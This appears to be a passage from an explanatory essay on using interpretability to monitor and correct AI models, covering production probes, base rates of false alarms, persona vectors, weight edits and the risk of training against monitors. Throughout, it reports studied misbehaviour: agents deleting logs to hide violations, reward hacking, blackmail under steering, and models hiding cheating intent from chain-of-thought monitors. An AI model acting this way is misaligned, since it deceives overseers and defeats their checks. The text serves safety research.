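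The strongest argument for the ambitious programme is that it might show that a model has no hidden aims. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that a full account of a model might provide guarantees, such as certainty that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks what the pragmatic approach could offer instead. Measurable tasks work well when researchers know what they are looking for, such as how often a model misbehaves after they suppress its awareness of tests. But researchers can't count hidden aims that nobody has thought of, so they can't tell from success on known tasks whether they have looked hard enough.

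A commenter on the DeepMind team's post objects for a different reason, arguing that important discoveries usually come from curiosity and that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's work around its eventual uses. Another replies that most progress comes from modest steps, which can greatly reduce the risk from AI even if nothing "solves" alignment. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* is less hopeful about combining the two approaches. Interpretability methods take more resources than methods that use only text, so if researchers judge both by the same score, only work that improves the score will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The essay says that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace a description to the part of the activation that led to it, and the description may be invented.

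That verdict on the autoencoders seems too harsh, given that edits to their descriptions have changed what models do. But the critics' doubts about verifying alignment are harder to answer, and some pragmatists share them. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview, Nanda said he sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field by listing improvements it has led to, such as better model architectures inspired by induction heads. These improvements show that interpretability is useful, but not that it can verify alignment, because a better architecture is not evidence that a model lacks a hidden aim.

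A full account might not provide that evidence either. The XOR network had only six hidden neurons, yet tens of thousands of readings fit its complete wiring. Someone with a complete account of the agent would also have to show that every reading that fits it rules out concealment. The company doesn't need to show that to stop its agent from deleting logs, because a partial explanation that passes the six checks would give it something specific to correct and test. The company would need much more before it let the agent look after the only copy of its own records.

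## Using internal readings to monitor and correct a model

Monitoring is the least invasive use of an internal reading because it leaves the model unchanged. The company with the missing log could run its violation probe on every token its agent reads or writes, and pause the agent whenever the score is high. It could also have a second model read the agent's written reasoning, which needs no access to activations, but this is becoming less effective with models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey cites this as one reason Anthropic needs monitors that inspect activations directly. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI runs misalignment monitoring on all of the model's tool use by outside customers, which takes significant computing power.

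Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examine two abilities that make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor. The first is solving problems without a chain of thought, which lets a model carry out a plan without writing it down. The second is controlling what the chain of thought contains, which could let a model leave the plan out. Better text prediction and some architecture changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second. These abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor. But developers adopt most of these changes to make models more capable, so they are unlikely to stop, and Wang and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models become more intelligent.

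### Probes in production

A probe takes very little compute to run. For an activation of 10,000 numbers, it does 10,000 multiplications per token, while Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters per token, roughly ten million times as many.

Google runs probes on Gemini, its main family of models, to catch people who want help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed these probes, which concern the user's purpose rather than the model's, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The main difficulty was that probes that worked on short prompts often failed on long ones. This can happen when a probe averages its scores across all tokens. If ten tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.0005 in a prompt of 100,000. Letting the highest-scoring tokens decide the result was part of the solution, but the probes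 also needed more varied training data.

Relying on the highest scores makes false alarms more likely in longer transcripts, because every extra token is another chance of one. The measure of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 has the same problem. Anyone who quotes a false-alarm rate should therefore specify whether it applies to tokens, messages or whole transcripts.

Even a very low rate per transcript can produce mostly false alarms when the bad behaviour is rare. Suppose that an agent hides a violation in 10 runs out of a million, and that a probe catches 99% of those runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

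- genuine alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a false-alarm rate of 1% on ordinary chat. At that rate, a million ordinary responses would produce about 10,000 false alarms. If there were also about 100 genuine alarms, only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine.

If a flag has only a 1% chance of being right, it doesn't justify accusing the agent of a cover-up, but it may justify a closer look. Suppose a language model then reads the thousand or so flagged transcripts and confirms 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about nine real cases and ten false ones, which a person could review in a day. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the word "unauthorised" triggers both, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors.

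OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that also runs in several stages, with activation probes in "Layer 0" followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Kramár and colleagues found that pairing a probe with a language model that reads the text gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

A much smaller share of alarms are false when the behaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) tested three leading open models on three benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted, in 50% to 96% of runs. If half of a million runs involved reward hacking, the same imaginary probe would raise 495,000 genuine alarms and only 500 false ones.

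The researchers used a difference of means on simple, artificial code examples to find a direction for reward hacking. They then searched ordinary internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an AI that hid information in its maps so that it could reconstruct the original photographs later. Neither passage closely resembles the code examples, which suggests that the direction represents something like gaming a measure, not just a style of programming. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports that its probes caught cases that monitors of written reasoning missed.

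The high rates partly depend on what the researchers count as reward hacking. Their examples include copying a remembered solution, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. A probe that fires whenever a model reasons about hidden tests could score well without distinguishing a model that cheats from one that only recognises that it could. This may not matter much for training, since a developer would want to know about both, but it matters a great deal for judging a particular act.

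Anthropic also has monitors in production, some based on tools that translate activations into text (verbalizers). Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough yet to be a primary defence. The same base rates would apply to them as to probes, and a verbalizer's output can also describe a motive that the model never had.

### Tracing a fault to its source

Internal readings can help explain why a model learned to misbehave, which is more useful than knowing only that it does. The clearest case so far is Claude Opus 4.6's habit of answering English prompts in Russian, where an internal reading led to the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five transcripts in which early versions of the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often descriptions of the activations named each language. In every transcript, the descriptions named the language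 of the eventual reply long before the model began writing in it. They rarely named other foreign languages, so the tool that produced them wasn't just mentioning languages at random.

The timing pointed to the training examples with translated prompts and untranslated replies. If the model had reasonably inferred the language from the prompt, the language should have appeared after a clue. It often appeared before any plausible clue, as though the model treated an English prompt as coming from a foreigner. Training on such examples would teach it to do that.

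The researchers suspected these examples existed before they found them, which is good evidence that the examples cause the switching. The decisive test would be to retrain the model without them and see whether it stops switching. If it does, the developer has removed the cause and doesn't need to steer the model or tell it to answer in English. Our company might similarly find that its agent had trained on tasks where the fastest way to earn a reward was to delete a log. Goodfire's researchers want to use their probes this way to find broken environments and impossible tasks that encourage cheating, and fix them before training continues.

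### Steering a trait away

When no bad batch of data turns up, a developer can change the activations instead. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the search for directions that represent traits of character:

1. Someone supplies the name of a trait, such as "sycophancy", and a short description. A language model writes opposing pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it, with questions that might bring it out.
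2. The model under study answers the questions under both prompts, and a grader picks out the answers that show the trait and those that don't.
3. The *persona vector* is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of answers.

The researchers focused on "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Subtracting a trait's persona vector while the model answered reduced that trait, but it also lowered the model's scores on a general knowledge test. This is a common side effect of steering, because the vector overlaps with other things the model uses, and steering affects all of them at every token, even when the trait would never have come up.

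More surprisingly, they also steered towards the trait during training. Suppose the training examples reward a slightly sycophantic style, and matching them requires an activation of 3 along the sycophancy direction. The model starts at 0, so training changes its weights until they supply the 3. Now suppose the developer adds 3 to the activation throughout training. The model already matches the examples in this respect, so training doesn't push the weights to supply the 3. After training, the developer stops adding it, and the activation returns to 0. In the experiments, this *preventative steering* limited the unwanted traits and damaged general ability less than subtracting the vector after training did.

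The toy calculation also shows that this method works only if training would have produced the trait by moving along that particular direction. A model might learn to flatter people in some other way, and the reading along the persona vector would then stay low while the flattery increased. In these experiments, the shift along a persona vector correlated strongly with the change in the trait (0.76 to 0.97) across models fine-tuned on different data. But a developer who has just trained with the vector should test for flattery by reading the model's answers, not by measuring the same vector again.

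Persona vectors can also flag problematic training examples before training begins. The researchers compared the model's activations on each training answer with its activations on the answer it would have given by itself. A large difference along the "evil" or "sycophancy" vector means the example is likely to push the model toward that trait. This method caught some examples that a language model reading the text had missed.

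*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) investigates why a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice, sometimes becomes malicious on unrelated subjects. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training, and looked for features that had become more active. The one that stood out was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

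The remedy that took the least work was further training, without any steering. A few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour, even when they had nothing to do with the original fault. However, in the coding model that had learned to cheat, safety training improved behaviour in chat but left the misbehaviour in place when the model worked as an agent. A developer who repairs a model with a few hundred conversations should therefore test it on the tasks it will do.

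Emotions can influence a model's choices in a similar way. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* described directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for emotions such as "desperate" and "calm". Steering towards desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on coding tasks it couldn't solve honestly, while steering towards calm made both less likely. In some steered runs, the model cheated while its reasoning still read as composed and methodical, so someone monitoring only the text would have seen no sign of desperation.

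Even if the model doesn't feel desperate, an emotion direction for desperation might give a developer early warning of many kinds of misconduct, because a desperate agent might delete a log, fake a test result or threaten a colleague. But covering so many kinds of misconduct makes the signal less precise. An agent can represent desperation because it is talking to a desperate customer, and suppressing the direction might make it worse at helping that customer.

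### Editing the weights

Steering has to be applied every time the model runs, whereas an edit to the weights is permanent. Language models can now make such edits. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of two small networks that had learned to fail at simple control tasks. One drove a car that had to roll backwards to gather enough speed to climb a hill, but it always pushed forwards. The other had to land a spacecraft but only hovered. Claude also received the code for each task and a recording of one failed attempt. It had to reply with changes to the weights without testing them.

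All five of Claude's edits to the driving network raised the success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%. The best edit to the lander reached 85.6%. Claude also diagnosed both networks correctly. The car's output layer favoured pushing right whatever happened, and the lander held its vertical speed at zero and hardly responded to its height.

The edits were cruder than the diagnoses. In the driving network, Claude turned one neuron into a detector for the direction of travel and made its output strong enough to override everything else. In the lander, it rebuilt a published landing program from memory and disconnected the neurons that produced the learned hovering. Kundu calls these grafted controllers, not repairs. When Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a car that stalled at a ramp, the model also added a separate pathway, but this one switched off after the ramp and the trained network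 continued driving. The difference between a graft and a repair matters for an agent that deletes logs. A developer could probably graft on a rule against typing "rm audit.log", but the rule would leave any aim of hiding violations unchanged.

One repair was to a real language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that scored 6.7% on a set of 500 hard maths problems. Every answer it finished was correct, but in 93.3% of its attempts it kept reasoning until it ran out of room, mostly by repeating sentences that began with "Wait". Claude could test its edits on practice problems and see average activations from those runs. Claude's best edit changed 6,144 of the model's roughly 752 million weights and raised the score to 58.1%.

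That edit did two things. It made the model less likely to write "Wait" and more likely to write the marker that ends its reasoning. It also multiplied every token's score by 0.68, which has the same effect as changing the *temperature*, a setting in the sampling software. The software divides all the scores by the temperature *T* before the softmax, so

softmax(0.68 · *z* / *T*) = softmax(*z* / (*T* / 0.68))

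where *z* stands for the scores. Kundu sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and the edit raised it in effect to 0.88. In the two-word model, "Sure" leads "Sorry" by 1, which gives it a probability of 84% at a temperature of 0.6 and 76% at 0.88. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, so the model escapes more easily from a loop. The software also penalised tokens that the model had already used, and shrinking the scores made that penalty weigh more.

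Kundu therefore tested a model with only the scaling.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Hard maths (MATH-500) | School maths (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard maths answers that hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.7% | 11.6% | 22.2% | 93.3% |
| Scaling only | 20.9% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 79.0% |
| Whole edit | 58.1% | 68.2% | 54.2% | 32.7% |

The scaling accounts for 28% of the improvement in hard maths, about half of the improvement in school maths and nearly all of the improvement in following instructions. Anyone could have got this part by changing a setting, without access to the weights. The rest came from changes to particular tokens, which are also shallow because they act on the model's output rather than its reasoning.

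In the study by Takehi and colleagues, Astra had made a deeper edit to the model. It found a direction associated with looping, removed it from the outputs of the MLPs in two layers, and reached 48.1% on the same test. Claude considered removing the difference between activations on looping and finished answers, but decided against it because that difference also reflected how hard the problems were. Differences of means often have this weakness. The shallower edit did at least as well as Astra's.

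Claude helped Qwen by removing an obstacle, not by teaching it mathematics. As a control, Kundu asked Claude to improve Gemma 3 270M, which seldom loops, and its score didn't improve because Claude couldn't supply an ability that Gemma lacked. If an agent has learned to hide violations, that behavior is less like a loop, because it doesn't depend on one word such as "Wait" and no benchmark score would rise sharply when somebody removed it.

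### Training what a model would say

Training can change a model more broadly than a hand-made edit, and research on internal readings has led to a new training method. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if asked might also change how it acts when nobody asks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this with *counterfactual reflection training*. The researchers interrupted the model in situations that called for ethical judgement, asked it to reflect, and trained it to state certain ethical principles in reply. They did not train it on how to act in those situations.

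The model nevertheless behaved measurably better when nobody interrupted it. In the same situations, the Jacobian lens now showed words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity". The better behaviour depended on these new representations, which the training had put there. When the researchers removed them from the activations, most of the improvement disappeared.

The experiment also makes the word "honest" in the readout unreliable as evidence. Before the training, finding it as an agent opened audit.log might have been mildly reassuring. Afterwards, it would be there because somebody had trained the agent to say it, and it might also appear in runs where the agent deletes the file. The model's own account of its reasons becomes unreliable in the same way, since the training works by rewriting that account.

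This is a mild version of the more general objection that a measure stops being a good measure once someone trains on it. Suppose a developer trains the little model with a penalty whenever its refusal probe, which reads the second coordinate of the activation, fires on harmful requests. Training could stop the probe from firing by making the model no longer represent harm, or by moving the information into a third coordinate that later neurons learn to use but the probe doesn't read.

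Something like this has already happened with written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model in training whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong optimisation pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in the chain of thought.

One reply is that it depends on how the penalty reaches the weights. If a developer calculates how each weight affects the probe's score and changes the weights to lower it, training gets exact directions for moving the activations out of the probe's sight. In reinforcement learning, the score can instead form part of the reward, and the update is roughly

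change in weights ∝ reward × ∇ log *P*(response)

where ∇ log *P*(response) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that response more likely. This makes whole responses more or less likely. It doesn't reward the model for producing the same response with different activations.

Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, using coding tasks where models could cheat by writing the expected test results into their code. As the argument predicts, the penalty didn't teach models to disguise their activations. Some learned to justify their cheating in the text, which lowered the probe's score. Activations also drifted during reinforcement learning even without the penalty, so a probe could fail even when no model had been trained against it. The models became honest when the penalty was large enough and the limit on how far training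 could change them was strong enough.

Another reply is to keep some readings out of training. A developer can train on one probe and judge the result with a different method, preferably one that reads other layers or uses behaviour. But using the held-back method to choose between models is also a weak form of training. Suppose a held-back probe misses one dishonest version in 20. If the developer keeps retraining until a version passes, and the first 20 versions are all dishonest, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that the developer will end up choosing one the probe missed.

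Using readings to find faults in the training data is safer because a developer can correct the data without rewarding the model for any particular activation. For example, Anthropic's researchers traced Opus 4.6's Russian replies to bad training examples, which a developer could then correct. I expect some risk to remain, though, because people tend to stop looking for faulty data when the readings look good.

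### Whose values?

Correcting a model requires a view of what it should do. Nobody disputes that a model shouldn't get stuck in loops or unexpectedly switch to Russian. It is much harder to say which outcomes a model should prefer, and some researchers have tried to find out which ones it already prefers.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a number of lives. They then looked for a *utility*, a number for each outcome that would account for the choices. Their model gives each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), and predicts

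*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)] )

where Φ turns a score into a probability using the normal curve. If two outcomes have utilities 1 and 0 and their variances add up to 1, a model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. Their answers contradicted each other less often, and simple probes predicted the utilities of outcomes more accurately from their activations. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. Some of these values were undesirable. GPT-4o, for example, seemed to value lives differently depending on the country.

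In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt that such surveys measure anything so stable. They found that models' expressed preferences varied a lot with how the questions were laid out, and that small choices of method could change the conclusion.

The exchange rates between lives are especially fragile, because they magnify small leanings. Suppose utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives *N*:

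*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Suppose the variances add up to 1 and *a* is 0.1, so that the model chooses to save ten people over one only 59% of the time. Suppose also that it favors country A over country B in 55% of choices between equal numbers of people, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.13 between the two values of *b*. The model is then indifferent between saving one person in country A and *e*^(0.13/0.1), or more than three, in country B. A slight bias can thus seem like a large difference in how the model values lives when it is forced to choose and its choices depend only weakly on the number of people. A 55% bias would still be worth correcting, but it isn't the same as a considered view that one life is worth three.

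The probes need the usual controls, including a comparison with a classifier that sees only the text. Descriptions of good and bad outcomes use different words, so such a classifier might predict much of a model's ranking. Even a genuine ranking in the activations may not guide what an agent does. An agent could rate "the company keeps complete records" very highly in a survey and never draw on that rating when it needs 20 gigabytes of disk space. The case for calling the ranking a value would be much stronger if changing its representation changed both the survey answers and the choice of file.

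Even an exact reading of a model's values would only describe them, not show what they should be. To improve a model, Mazeika and colleagues needed a target to train it towards, and they chose the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens. That choice is defensible, but it didn't come from the activations. A different assembly, or a rule that protects minorities from majorities, would give a different target, and people have good reasons to disagree about which to use.

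Searching a model's internals for human values doesn't solve this problem either. A model learns from text written by people who prized honesty and people who prized loyalty, and it can represent both values. Measuring how strongly it represents each would reveal something about its training text, but a value isn't right just because it is common.

The company would face the same difficulty on a small scale. Suppose audit.log had also contained an employee's medical details, and a thorough investigation found that the agent deleted the file because it ranked the employee's privacy above a complete record. Every reading might be correct, and steering might reliably reverse the ranking, but the company would still have to decide whether to reverse it. That decision depends on what the company owes its employee and its auditors, and on what the law requires.
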